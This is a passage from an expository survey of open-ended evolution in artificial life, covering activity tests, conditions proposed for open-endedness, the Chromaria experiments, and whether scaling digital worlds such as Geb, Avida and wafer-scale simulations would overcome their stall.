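In 1999, Maley tried to pass the original test with the simplest models he could devise. In the first, Urmodel 1, species with 32-digit genotypes mutate as they spread across an empty grid. Diversity grows until the run ends, but there is no selection, so the model is indistinguishable from its shadow. In Urmodel 2, selection favours species that differ from their neighbours, and new activity falls towards zero.

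Urmodel 3 gives each square of the grid a fixed "host", also a string of 32 binary digits. The evolving species are parasites, and a parasite's fitness is the number of digits that match its host. A parasite can take a square from a neighbour if it matches the host there at least as well, and it occasionally spreads to a host that no parasite has used before. Diversity, mean activity and new activity all rise. Maley called this the first artificial system with unbounded evolutionary activity, but added that "no one would be satisfied" with it as an example of open-ended evolution. The niches come from outside the evolving population, and the parasites never do anything surprising. The 32 digits also limit the number of different genotypes to about 4.3 billion.

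It is doubtful that Urmodel 3 passed. Its new activity was lower than its shadow's throughout the run, and Maley had to assume that the two curves would eventually cross. Channon rejects the claim that it passed, both for that reason and because Maley stopped the model while it was still filling the grid. Maley's main complaint, which applies whether or not the curves cross, is that the statistics measure how much lasts and how much arrives, and neither has much to do with whether the new arrivals are interesting.

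His fourth model, Urmodel 4, shows the opposite error. Its hosts evolve too, so any successful parasite soon meets resistance and disappears. Selection is intense, yet mean activity is lower than in the shadow, where no resistance builds up against successful parasites. A test based on age can therefore miss rapid adaptation. Maley suggested counting components that spread faster than they would by chance, even if they soon vanish.

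In 2005, Stout and Spector tried to get systems that nobody would consider lifelike to pass the test. Channon describes their attempts in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024). The attempts included populations that drifted at random, populations with a fixed fitness function, and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals. None reached the unbounded class. With simple fitness functions, more innovation generally meant less persistence, and the test requires both. Stout and Spector attributed this result to the shadow and to Channon's way of correcting each component separately. Channon has an obvious interest in this verdict. Still, the experiments show that the test is hard to pass by accident, though they cannot show that a system that passes is open-ended in the sense people care about.

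In a recent experiment, the result depended on the choice of statistic. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) did 20 runs, each of 2 million time steps, of a simulated world in which agents eat one another. They treated each value of an inherited trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene. Total activity seemed to grow without bound in 8 runs and levelled off in 4, and the other 8 were unclear. After they subtracted the activity of a regularly reset shadow, activity was bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was almost always zero. The second result deserves more weight because subtracting the shadow removes the effect of luck. But they judged the curves by eye, and they suspect that counting individuals or species instead of genes might change the outcome.

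### Several measures instead of one verdict

Dolson and colleagues think that sorting systems into open-ended and not open-ended has mostly been unproductive. Their MODES toolbox measures four things separately, so researchers can see which ones improve when they change a system. It also replaces the shadow, which is hard to build for many systems, with a simpler filter that counts a component only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later.

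Suppose genotypes A and B passed the filter at the last check, C passed at an earlier check, and B, C and D pass now.

- Change is the number of components that were not there at the last check. Here it is 2, for C and D.
- Novelty is the number that have never passed before. Here it is 1, for D.
- Diversity, which the toolbox calls ecology, is the Shannon entropy $-\sum_c P(c)\log_2 P(c)$, where $P(c)$ is the share of component $c$. Three equal shares give 1.58, while shares of 98%, 1% and 1% give only 0.16.
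- Complexity is the largest number of meaningful positions in any one genome. A position is meaningful if knocking it out lowers fitness.

The last measure is crude. If a genome contains two copies of a vital gene, knocking out either one does no harm, so neither counts. As a result, fragile genomes can look more complex than robust ones.

A test on strings of 20 digits with randomly generated fitness rules showed why change and novelty should be measured separately. When the researchers penalised strings for resembling one another, change stayed high to the end but novelty did not, because the populations were cycling through genotypes they had already found. In Avida, whether evolution appeared to stall also depended on the measure. Novelty slowly declined, while complexity was still rising at the end of the runs that rewarded logic functions. Without those rewards, complexity rose quickly,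 fell back and levelled off.

Channon objects that the filter shows that a lineage lasted, but not that it lasted because it was useful. Dolson and her co-authors accept that some neutral drift gets through the filter, and regard this mostly as an advantage, since drift can matter in evolution. They also recommend fitting curves to the data to decide whether growth is bounded, because a line that seems to flatten on a graph may still be rising.

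### An observer who learns

All these measures require someone to name the components beforehand. Hughes and colleagues avoid this by defining open-endedness through an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict the next ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting output $T$ after studying the first $t$ outputs, and let $\mathbb{E}$ denote the expected value. To count as open-ended, the system must meet two conditions.

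The first is novelty. However much the observer has studied, and whichever future output we pick, a still later one will be harder to predict from what the observer knows now:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The second is learnability. Any given output becomes easier to predict if the observer has studied more of what came before it:

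$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Television noise shows why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. A screen of random dots is learnable, because the observer gets better at estimating how often each kind of dot appears. But once the observer knows these frequencies, no future picture is harder to predict than any other, so there is no novelty. If someone keeps switching to channels with unrelated patterns of noise, each switch can bring a surprise, but the output is not learnable because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Neither television is open-ended, though a simple count of new pictures would rise forever on both.

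Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Aircraft designs that teach an engineering student something new would be incomprehensible to a mouse and already familiar to an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace. The observer's memory matters because someone who reads ever more advanced encyclopedia articles will eventually forget the early ones and stop understanding the later ones. The observer also decides which features are worth predicting, which is how the definition handles what counts as interesting.

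By this definition, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, counts as open-ended because it kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. This is unexpected because AlphaGo was trained only to win at Go, which makes it a directed search in the terms used here. Taylor's complaint that Tierra's later innovations were "more-of-the-same" is an informal judgement of the same type, since someone who had studied the early parasites and hosts would probably find the later ones less and less surprising.

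Researchers are still proposing new measures of open-endedness. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, say the field still lacks a test that works regardless of what a system is made of. Their measure is zero for a system that settles into one repeating cycle, and grows with the number of different cycles the system passes through and how long they last. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) uses a measure from physics to replace uninterpretable neural-network scores.

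### Judging by eye

People watching the digital worlds mostly haven't seen inventions that the statistics missed, as they should have if measurement were the whole problem. Dolson and colleagues report a consensus among researchers that the field is not particularly close to a fully open-ended system, though they disagree about what one would be. De Pinho and Sinapayen find that no artificial system seems to match the biosphere. Channon, whose own system passed the strictest test, still calls it an unsolved challenge to create a world in which anyone can readily see a long series of increasingly complex behaviours evolve.

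Researchers also probably didn't miss a major innovation by counting the wrong components. Bedau and colleagues concede that their statistics cannot directly register a new kind of component, but they expect a major innovation to leave traces at other levels. A count of cell types, for example, would have jumped when multicellular life arose. Echo's data contained no such jump. Standish applied an entirely different measure to Tierra, estimating how much of a creature's code matters, and also found no growth. Better measures could change the verdict on borderline cases such as Geb, and they might make nature's record look less exceptional. But they would not make the artificial worlds built so far look anything like a rainforest, so most of the stall needs another explanation.

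## The view that a necessary condition was missing

Many researchers think the digital worlds stalled because their designers left something out. The standard conditions for evolution are variation, heredity and selection. Tierra, Avida and Echo met all three and still stalled. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Turney, 2018) argues that these conditions are sufficient for a limited type of evolution but not for open-ended evolution. Other researchers have tried to list what else a digital world needs.

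### Two lists of conditions

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose four conditions for any open-ended world, however little it resembles Earth:

- An individual must pass a non-trivial test, the minimal criterion, before it can reproduce. On Earth, the test is to develop and maintain working reproductive machinery. Without a test, the population could decay into trivial forms. The first individual must pass it too, or evolution could never start.
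- New individuals must create new ways of passing the test. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before there were trees. Designers can't supply these opportunities themselves, because nobody could write an endless ladder of tasks.
- Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world. Otherwise the designer would have to pick the best opportunity for each of them, including opportunities that did not exist when the run began.
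- The size and complexity of the phenotype must have no built-in ceiling.

Soros and Stanley left competition off the list on purpose, because ranking individuals against one another may throw away promising odd forms.

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gives five requirements:

- Individuals must be robust enough to survive until they reproduce.
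- The medium, meaning the world's materials and physical laws, must allow a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions.
- Individuals must be able to have offspring more complex than themselves. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann began working out how a machine could do this. The machine carries a description of itself and uses it twice, as instructions for building the offspring and as text to copy into it. If a mutation adds a part to the description, the offspring gets both the part and the longer description. Two parents can also produce something more complex than either, for example when one organism takes up another's genes.
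- Mutations must often lead from one viable form to another that is about as fit or fitter. Otherwise evolution gets stuck in dead ends.
- Something must keep driving evolution. Competition for limited resources creates selection, and organisms keep changing the conditions that other organisms have to adapt to.

The two lists overlap, but none of the items match exactly.

| Soros and Stanley | Closest item in Taylor | Main difference |
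|---|---|---|
| Minimal criterion | Robust reproducers | The criterion must be demanding and need not involve self-copying. Robust reproducers only have to survive long enough to reproduce. |
| New ways to pass the test | Continuing drive | The drive includes competition. |
| Individuals decide their own interactions | None | A rich medium allows many interactions, but individuals need not choose them. |
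| No ceiling on the phenotype | Unlimited medium; more complex offspring | The five-item list separates what could exist from what parents can produce. |
| None | Mutational paths | The four-item list takes a good genetic representation for granted, as a prerequisite for any evolution. |

Taylor claims that his requirements are sufficient as well as necessary, while Soros and Stanley claim only that theirs are necessary.

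### The Chromaria experiments

Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a digital world meant to satisfy all four of their conditions while differing from Earth in important ways. Its creatures are coloured shapes in a flat white world with coloured borders. Each creature starts at the centre and steers with a neural network that receives the colours beneath and in front of the creature. It gets one attempt to plant itself, and must do so some distance from the centre. If the colours there are close enough to its own, it stays for the rest of the run and joins a queue of up to 100 parents, which take turns to have offspring. Otherwise, it disappears.

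The computer sorts the pixels of the body and of the sensed area into eight colours, then adds up the differences between each colour's share of the body and its share of the area. The creature can plant only if the total is less than 1. A creature that is half magenta and half blue could plant on ground that is 70% magenta and 30% blue, because the total is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. It could not plant on pure white, where the total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.

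At first, creatures can match only the borders or the background. But planted bodies become part of the environment, so a creature with new colours gives later creatures something new to match. The first creature needed a preliminary search, in which the researchers bred its body by picking the variants they wanted and then used novelty search to find a neural network that could plant it.

The experiment removed one condition, the creation of new opportunities, by making the creatures unable to sense one another. Soros and Stanley did five normal and five altered runs in each of two worlds, one with magenta and blue borders and the other with cyan and blue borders. Each run lasted 50,000 reproductions. The population spread to new places and new colours in every normal run but in none of the altered ones. The creatures' paths also varied more in the normal runs. The average variance in their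 positions was 1,579 against 625 in the magenta world, and 1,273 against 380 in the cyan one.

The difference is large but not very surprising, because creatures that cannot sense one another can only match the borders and the background, so they soon run out of things to discover. The variance also measures how widely the creatures roamed, not whether they were still doing anything new at the end.

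In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), Soros, Cheney and Stanley followed this up by varying the minimal criterion. They did 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions each and counted how many of 216 colour categories the creatures' bodies reached.

| Minimal criterion | Required match | Runs | Average categories reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
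| Strict | 95% | 10 | 51 | Little change from the first creature |
| Moderate, as in 2014 | 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
| Forgiving | 75% | 10 | 216 | The most varied behaviour, but less order |
| None | – | 10 | 216 | Early chaos, then a complete halt |

Without a criterion, every creature had offspring whatever it did, so nothing preserved the ability to plant, and eventually the whole breeding population lost it. Crashing into walls became common, and the world stopped changing because no new bodies were added to it. With any of the three criteria, the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over the run.

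These results support the idea that evolution needs some test, but they don't show that colour matching was the important part. The runs without a criterion also dropped the rules that a creature must try to plant and must move first. And the forgiving criterion may have required hardly any match. If 87.5% corresponds to a total difference below 1, as it did in 2014, then 75% corresponds to a total below 2. Two sets of shares can differ by at most 2, so any creature that shared even a little colour with the ground would pass. Evolution may have avoided collapse mainly because creatures had to move and try to plant.

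More complex bodies did not always lead to more sophisticated behaviour either. In the moderate runs, these bodies made the scenery harder to interpret, so some creatures ignored the colours, moved in a smooth arc and planted once they faced a certain direction.

Minimal criterion coevolution and POET, two later search methods, apply the idea of a pass-or-fail test to pairs of problems and solvers.

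### Why most worlds produce only one kind of novelty

Chromaria's creatures found new colours and new routes, but all they ever did was move and plant. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, would probably call most of this exploratory novelty. He distinguishes three kinds, based on a scheme from Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*. A simulated world of creatures that crawl on land can illustrate all three:

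- Exploratory novelty fits the existing description of the system. A creature might evolve limbs of a new length.
- Expansive novelty requires a new description but no new concepts. Creatures might start walking where all earlier ones slithered, since both are ways of moving over land.
- Transformational novelty requires a new concept. A creature might start to fly.

A system could be open-ended in any of these ways if it kept producing that kind of novelty. Banzhaf and his co-authors did not count exploratory novelty as open-ended. Taylor does, because even a fixed range of possibilities can be too large for evolution to exhaust in the lifetime of the universe.

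He also examines the usual proposals for keeping evolution going, in which organisms engage in arms races, alter their surroundings, or evolve new mutation rates and new ways of turning genes into bodies. These processes can keep a population exploring, but none of them adds to the range of possible phenotypes, which depends on the building blocks and the laws of the world. So the continuing drive he required in 2015 would by itself provide only exploratory novelty.

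In nature, physics and chemistry always contained the extra possibilities, and organisms had to find ways to reach them. One way is through parts with several properties, because a structure that evolved for one use may also have another. Another way is to combine parts into something that does what none of them could do alone. For example, combining subroutines can produce a new algorithm, whereas connecting batteries in series only raises the voltage.

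Digital worlds often allow the second route. Geb's neural networks, for example, can gain new functions from new connections. But most of these worlds have very simple physics and parts with few properties, so even a clever new combination has little to exploit. According to Taylor, the most impressive artificial examples of transformational novelty come from physical devices, which can exploit real physics.

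### What Tierra's rules exclude

Nils Barricelli, who built one of the first artificial worlds in the 1950s, noticed this limit early. His organisms were whole numbers that reproduced and mutated. Taylor quotes his conclusion that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

Tierra has a much richer set of rules, but they still exclude even a food chain. If a mutation made a creature try to overwrite its neighbour and feed on the remains, Tierra would block the write and treat it as an error, which would move the creature closer to the front of the reaper's queue. Even if the attack worked, the predator would gain nothing, because Tierra has no matter. A creature that copies itself creates each instruction from nothing, so it has no use for another creature's body as food. No mutation can change these rules, because they are part of the simulated computer and not the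 creatures' code.

Removing the write protection would cause a different problem. In Core War, an earlier system, programs could overwrite one another freely, and Taylor credits Tierra's protection with making prolonged evolution possible. The protection made Tierra's reproducers robust but isolated them from one another. Ray therefore met one of Taylor's requirements in a way that partly compromised another, which suggests that designers can't meet the requirements one at a time.

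### Major transitions

The ingredient researchers name most often is the major transition, in which individuals combine into a new kind of individual. Taylor and colleagues report that at York, both Guillaume Beslon and David Ackley called it the most important aspect of open-ended evolution. Moreno (2022) notes in *Engineering Scalable Digital Models to Study Major Transitions in Evolution* that artificial life researchers regard such transitions as a hallmark of true open-endedness.

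Banzhaf argued in a talk at York that evolution could produce novelty practically without limit if it kept adding levels of organisation. Parts can combine in only a limited number of ways at any one level, but each new level makes the number of possibilities grow exponentially.

Ackley pointed out that no finite world could keep going through such transitions forever, because each one leaves fewer, larger and slower individuals. Suppose a world has room for a million cells and each transition packs 100 individuals into one. The world has room for 10,000 individuals after the first transition, 100 after the second and only one after the third. Ackley concluded that researchers need designs that could in principle grow indefinitely.

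Some digital worlds do contain multicellular creatures. In *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System*, Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria (2024) describe ten qualitatively distinct body forms from DISHTINY, a system in which self-copying programs occupy a grid of 14,400 cells and form multicellular groups. This is considerable variety, but they designed DISHTINY to study multicellularity, and a new body form is not a further transition.

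If major transitions are the missing ingredient, we also need to know what makes them possible. Part of Taylor's answer is that the organisation of individuals must itself be able to evolve. Echo does not allow this, because Holland fixed the structure of an agent in advance.

### The problem of having one example

These lists all face the objection that they rest on a single example, life on Earth. It has many features, and any of them could be essential or incidental. Comparing Earth with the stalled digital worlds doesn't help much, because each of those worlds differs from Earth in many ways at once.

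One reply is to build deliberately unnatural worlds. Lehman and Stanley (2015), in *Investigating Biological Assumptions through Radical Reimplementation*, argue that such worlds can help separate the fundamental features of life on Earth from the incidental ones. Chromaria is one such world. It has no predators or explicit competition, and the computer, not the organisms, produces the offspring. It did not turn out to be clearly open-ended, so it shows only that a more limited kind of evolution can do without these features. If it had been clearly open-ended, it would have shown the same for open-ended evolution.

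Banzhaf and colleagues reply that there are other examples, including languages, legal systems, economies, art and science. At York, Mark Bedau described work that uses patent records to trace how inventions lead to very different ones. Technology has features that biology lacks, such as deliberate design and inventions that derive from many earlier ones, so comparing the two can help show which biological details are unnecessary. But all these examples depend on human minds, which biological evolution produced, so they are not fully independent evidence.

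Researchers can also look for conditions mathematically. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, propose that an open-ended system must be undecidable, meaning that no program can always work out in advance which states will be adapted. They conjecture that without this property, a system's complexity could not keep growing steadily. This condition does not depend on Earth's history, but gives little practical guidance to someone designing an artificial world.

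### Necessary, sufficient or neither

The direct way to show that a condition is necessary is to remove it from a system that keeps going and see whether the system stops, but nobody has an artificial system that clearly keeps going. The two Chromaria experiments show that a minimal criterion and new opportunities matter in that system, but they did not test the other two conditions. In *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros (2018) later reported a wider set of experiments and called the project the first systematic test of such a framework. She also wrote that the field still lacked an empirically validated theory of what open-ended evolution requires.

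Chromaria is also the closest thing to a test of whether the four conditions are sufficient. By its designers' account it satisfies all of them, and the moderate runs were still changing after hundreds of thousands of reproductions. But the changes were mostly exploratory, and the rules left the creatures little else to discover. One could defend the list by arguing that Chromaria does not satisfy it, since each neural network can have at most 30,448 connections, which limits how complex the phenotype can be. But then Chromaria would not test whether the conditions are sufficient.

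Taylor's claim that his five requirements are sufficient is even harder to test. No artificial world clearly meets them all, and two of them, mutational paths and drive, come close to describing success. If a world stalls, one can always say that either ran out, but this hardly explains why it stalled. His requirement for a rich medium is more useful, because a designer can at least partly check it before starting a run. It also has the best support, since Tierra's rules exclude food chains however long it runs.

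But a rich medium is probably not enough. Steen Rasmussen, who works on simple artificial cells, argued at York that open-ended evolution requires complex or diverse components, but that adding them does not guarantee it.

Both lists include, in some form, the condition that organisms must keep changing one another's circumstances, but Nathaniel Virgo questioned it. Taylor and colleagues report that he thought fixed fitness rules might be enough if they allowed many qualitatively different solutions that evolution could reach through small changes. The Chromaria experiment is only weak evidence against this, because stopping the creatures from sensing one another removed their interactions and also almost everything they could have matched. Nobody tested them in a vast, varied landscape that stayed the same. Virgo tentatively concluded that digital worlds might just need larger search spaces,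 less trivial fitness rules, larger populations, weaker selection and more computer time.

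## The view that the runs were too small

The simplest explanation of the stall is Virgo's suggestion that the digital worlds may just have been too small. Life on Earth has had billions of years and vast populations. By comparison, a few hundred copies of Ray's ancestor filled Tierra, Geb held at most 400 agents, and each population in the EQU experiment had 3,600 creatures. *Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the biosphere contains $5 \times 10^{30}$ living cells, and that their DNA is comparable to the storage and processing capacity of at least $10^{20}$ supercomputers from around 2015.

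The digital worlds fall short in population size more than in number of generations. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (Moreno, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares Avida with Richard Lenski's long-running experiment on *E. coli* bacteria. Avida runs about 20,000 generations a day on one processor, while the bacteria go through about six. But an Avida population has about 10,000 members, and a flask of bacteria has an effective population of 30 million. So both produce roughly 200 million new individuals a day, though a bacterium and its surroundings are far richer than anything in Avida.

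A larger population gives rare innovations more chances to occur, and it leaves room for more species and more major transitions.

Supporters of this view also point to neural networks, which were a sideline in AI until graphics chips made it possible to train much larger ones. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* argues that open-ended evolution might benefit from more computing power in the same way, but calls this "by no means certain". The comparison shows that a method can look mediocre because it has only been tried at a small scale. Testing whether that is true of artificial evolution means enlarging a digital world and measuring what changes.

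### Raising the ceiling

Every digital world has a limit because computer memory is finite, but so does the biosphere, which has a finite number of atoms. It is therefore fairer to ask whether a world's limit increases when it gets more resources.

The computer scientist David Ackley's idea of indefinite scalability makes this question precise. *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation* (Ackley, 2016) defines a computer as indefinitely scalable if people can keep enlarging it without fundamentally redesigning it. Its owners may run out of money, space or electricity, but they must never hit a limit in the design, such as a central clock or a fixed supply of addresses. Even the $10^{38}$ addresses of the newer internet standard are too few, because the number is finite.

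*Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019) applied the idea to evolution. When the complexity of organisms in a world has reached a ceiling, it is indefinitely scalable if repeatedly raising the resource limits keeps raising that ceiling without end. Nobody can test an infinite series of increases, so in practice the claim means that nobody has yet found a point where the ceiling stops rising. Channon therefore recommends always stating how far the tests went.

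### Geb at sixteen sizes

Channon varied two limits in Geb, the world of neural-network agents that passed the activity test. The first was the world length $L$, the number of squares along each side of the grid, which allows at most $L^2$ agents. The second was the maximum number of neurons per agent, $N$. He tried world lengths of 10, 20, 40 and 80 with neuron limits of 20, 40, 80 and 160, and did 20 runs for each of the 16 combinations. Each run had billions of reproductions, and running times were measured in years.

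He defined an agent's complexity as the number of different genes involved in building its brain. For each combination, he averaged the complexity of the most complex agent over the 20 runs between time steps 2 million and 3 million.

When Channon raised only the neuron limit, complexity approached a ceiling. The same happened when he enlarged only the world. When he raised both together, complexity kept rising as far as he tested. A slight rearrangement of his formula shows why:

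$$C = a + b\,\log\frac{LN}{L+N}$$

Here $C$ is the complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants chosen to fit the data. If $L$ and $N$ are both 20, the fraction is 10. Raising $N$ to 160 while $L$ stays at 20 brings it to 17.8, and no value of $N$, however large, can bring it to 20. But doubling both limits brings it to exactly 20. A modest increase in both therefore achieves more than a huge increase in one. (Channon used a slightly adjusted formula for the runs in which only the world grew.)

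The need to raise both ceilings also helps to rule out two less interesting explanations. If larger brains had simply collected more useless genes, raising the neuron limit alone should have been enough. Enlarging the world alone should have been enough if a larger population was just more likely to include an unusually complex agent by chance.

This is the best evidence that size held a digital world back. It is also discouraging, because complexity grew only with the logarithm of scale. Each doubling of both the world's length and the limit on neurons per agent adds the same amount of complexity, however large the world already is. Ten doublings would multiply both limits by $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. The maximum population grows with the square of the length, so it would rise about a millionfold. Channon's largest world, with 80 squares on each side and room for 6,400 agents, would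 grow to 81,920 squares on each side and room for 6.7 billion. Since each agent could also have a thousand times as many neurons, the computing needed for each time step might grow a billionfold.

Channon thinks logarithmic growth would be enough to evolve fairly long sequences of new behaviours, and more complex behaviour than any digital world has yet shown. But he concludes that reaching complexity comparable to nature's in a feasible time "will almost certainly require a higher order of complexity scaling". Nobody yet knows how to achieve that scaling. He considers major transitions the most promising place to look, so he too ends up looking for a missing condition.

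His curve covers at most three doublings of both limits, too few to show that growth stays logarithmic in much larger worlds. A count of genes also doesn't measure ability, because one extra gene might make little difference to an agent or give it an entirely new skill. The behaviour of Geb's agents is too hard to interpret to tell which.

### How much computation nature used

Another way to judge the shortfall is to estimate how much computation natural evolution used. The best-known estimate is the "evolution anchor" in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. It adds up the work done by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains the main assumptions: about $10^{21}$ of our ancestors and other animals were alive at any time, and on average each one's nervous system did as much computing as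 a nematode worm's. At about $10^4$ operations per second for each animal, over about $10^{16}$ seconds, this gives

$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ operations.}$$

Today's computers fall far short of this. Moreno's 2026 talk, *Sampling- and Estimation-based Strategies for Data Collection in Wafer-Scale Evolution Simulations*, describes a possible future cluster of 2,048 giant AI chips that would perform $2.56 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second. Even that cluster would need about 12 trillion years, nearly 900 times the age of the universe.

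Cotra intended the figure as an upper bound, assuming that human engineers could search at least about as efficiently as natural selection. She gave it a weight of only 10% in the report's final average. But it may not be an upper bound. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that it covers only the animals' brains, while a simulation would also have to compute the world they live in. A commenter on the post replied that the environment need not take a larger share of the computing here than in Cotra's other estimates. Nobody knows how detailed a simulated world must be for intelligence to evolve in it, so the size of this correction is unclear.

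A more basic problem is that Cotra's estimate covers only one attempt, which we know succeeded and which may have been lucky. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however unlikely that was. If intelligence evolves on only one in a thousand planets with animals like Earth's, repeating the process should take about a thousand attempts, or $10^{44}$ operations. If it evolves on one in $10^{1000}$, no feasible amount of computing would be enough.

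This objection applies less to traits that evolved more than once. Octopuses and crows evolved to be good at solving problems independently of our ancestors, and we would exist even if they hadn't. This suggests that such abilities are not astronomically unlikely once animals with simple nervous systems exist. It is much weaker evidence about the likelihood of the earlier steps that all these animals share, such as the origin of complex cells, or of the last step to human intelligence.

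The estimate of $10^{41}$ operations is for human-level intelligence, so it doesn't show that open-ended evolution needs that many. Life was producing new forms long before any animal had a brain. The estimate rules out simulating every neuron in the history of animals, but a much smaller digital world could still keep producing new forms.

### Larger worlds so far

Much of the recent work on larger worlds comes from Moreno, Charles Ofria, Emily Dolson and their collaborators. Processors in large runs waste time waiting for one another. The group's DISHTINY system, in which cells form multicellular groups, avoids this by letting each processor carry on even when messages from its neighbours arrive late or get lost. Moreno and colleagues report that 64 linked processes then ran at 92% efficiency, compared with 47% when they had to stay synchronized. However, runs done this way can't be repeated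 exactly. Ackley also recommends giving up synchronization and exact repeatability on very large machines, since some part of them will always be failing.

The group has also used the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a chip built for AI that has more than 800,000 small processors. Each processor hosts its own small population, and some individuals migrate to neighbouring processors. In 2026 the group reported experiments with 226 million agents over 5 million generations, which took about ten minutes. Avida on a single processor would need about 15,000 years to produce as many offspring.

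But these agents could not invent anything. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set-up. Each genome consists of one number and 64 one-bit markers. The number is the agent's fitness. Mutation nudges it up or down, and agents with higher numbers are somewhat more likely to reproduce. The markers only show which agents are related. The experiments tested record-keeping, which is a serious problem on a chip with 48 kilobytes of memory per processor.

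They succeeded as tests of record-keeping. Singhvi and colleagues rebuilt family trees from a billion sampled genomes in under three hours. In the 2024 trials, the shape of the trees showed whether beneficial mutations had been possible. The trees also exposed a fault in a later simulation, where many lineages were travelling from the bottom of the chip to the top because migration slightly favoured that direction.

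A separate project on the same hardware studied genes that raise the mutation rate, causing many harmful mutations and a few useful ones. Even where these genes did not reliably take over permanently, they could temporarily spread to as much as 99.9% of the population. This is a discovery about large populations, but it doesn't show whether evolution keeps producing new kinds of things.

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) used fewer but more capable organisms in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their worlds held up to about 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network, and had no fitness function. Agents had to find water, energy and "biomass", the material they needed for offspring. In a world with a beach, early agents wandered ashore and died of thirst, so biomass built up on land. Some populations whose agents had a built-in compass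 then evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the water.

The foraging trips evolved in every compass run on grids of 256 by 256 cells or larger. On smaller grids they evolved less reliably, and populations were more likely to die out. This supports the view that small worlds can fail to produce behavior that evolves in larger ones, but it does not show that larger worlds keep producing new behavior. In the run described in most detail, on a 256 by 256 grid, the trips began around step 150,000, and the population then changed little until the run ended at step 2 million.

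The table shows how the number of individuals compares with what each one contains.

| World | Individuals alive at once | What each individual contains |
|---|---|---|
| Geb, largest setting | up to 6,400 | genes and a network of up to 160 neurons |
| Avida on one processor | about 10,000 | a self-copying program |
| Bejjani and colleagues | over 60,000 | a neural network with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers |
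| Singhvi and colleagues | about 191 million | one fitness number and 64 ancestry markers |

A large world can also stall. In *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, Chan (2023) ran Lenia, the system of smooth moving patterns, on a grid of 512 by 1,024 cells in which patterns carried their own genes and competed for space. At a normal mutation rate, copies of the starting pattern filled the world and evolution stopped. At a high rate, a burst of diverse patterns appeared, but a fast-spreading, flickering "goo" then wiped them out. Chan added a rule that altered the genes of overgrown patterns to slow their spread. Patterns that expanded more slowly then evolved, got around the rule and took over.

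The goo won because the rules rewarded rapid expansion. Someone who blames size could reply that half a million cells is still tiny, but a larger grid would not remove that reward. Chan recommends both larger worlds and changes to the rules, such as conserving matter and making patterns collect energy.

### How to tell scale from a missing condition

The most direct test would be to double the size of one world many more times than Channon did, without changing its rules. If size was the problem, complexity should eventually grow faster than the logarithm of the world's size, or the larger worlds should produce kinds of organism that the small ones never do, however long they run. If a condition is missing, each doubling should continue to add the same small amount of complexity or less, and changing the rules in a world of fixed size should help more than enlarging it.

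Both explanations could also be right. A rule that lets organisms merge into larger ones may achieve nothing in a world of 400 agents, because there are too few to merge. Researchers who changed only the rule or only the size would then see no improvement, and would wrongly conclude that the factor they changed doesn't matter. They therefore need to test worlds with and without the rule at both small and large sizes.

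Ten more doublings of Geb are not feasible for now, because the wafer-scale chip's 44 gigabytes of memory would leave less than seven bytes for each of 6.7 billion agents. Four more look feasible. They would give a world with 1,280 squares on each side and room for 1.6 million agents. Bejjani and colleagues ran a grid nearly that wide on one graphics processor in about ten hours, though with far fewer agents. The test would also need organisms whose behaviour people can understand. Otherwise the gene count could keep rising without anyone knowing whether the agents had learned to do anything new.

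## The view that fixed objectives block discovery

More computing power does not help a search that is heading the wrong way. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that ambitious goals usually mislead a search, because the discoveries that lead to a great result rarely resemble it. A search that rewards resemblance to the goal therefore throws away most of these discoveries, which they call stepping stones. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), which Stanley co-wrote, gives two examples from history. Microwave ovens came from research on radar, not on heating food. Computers depended on vacuum tubes and electricity, which nobody developed for computing.

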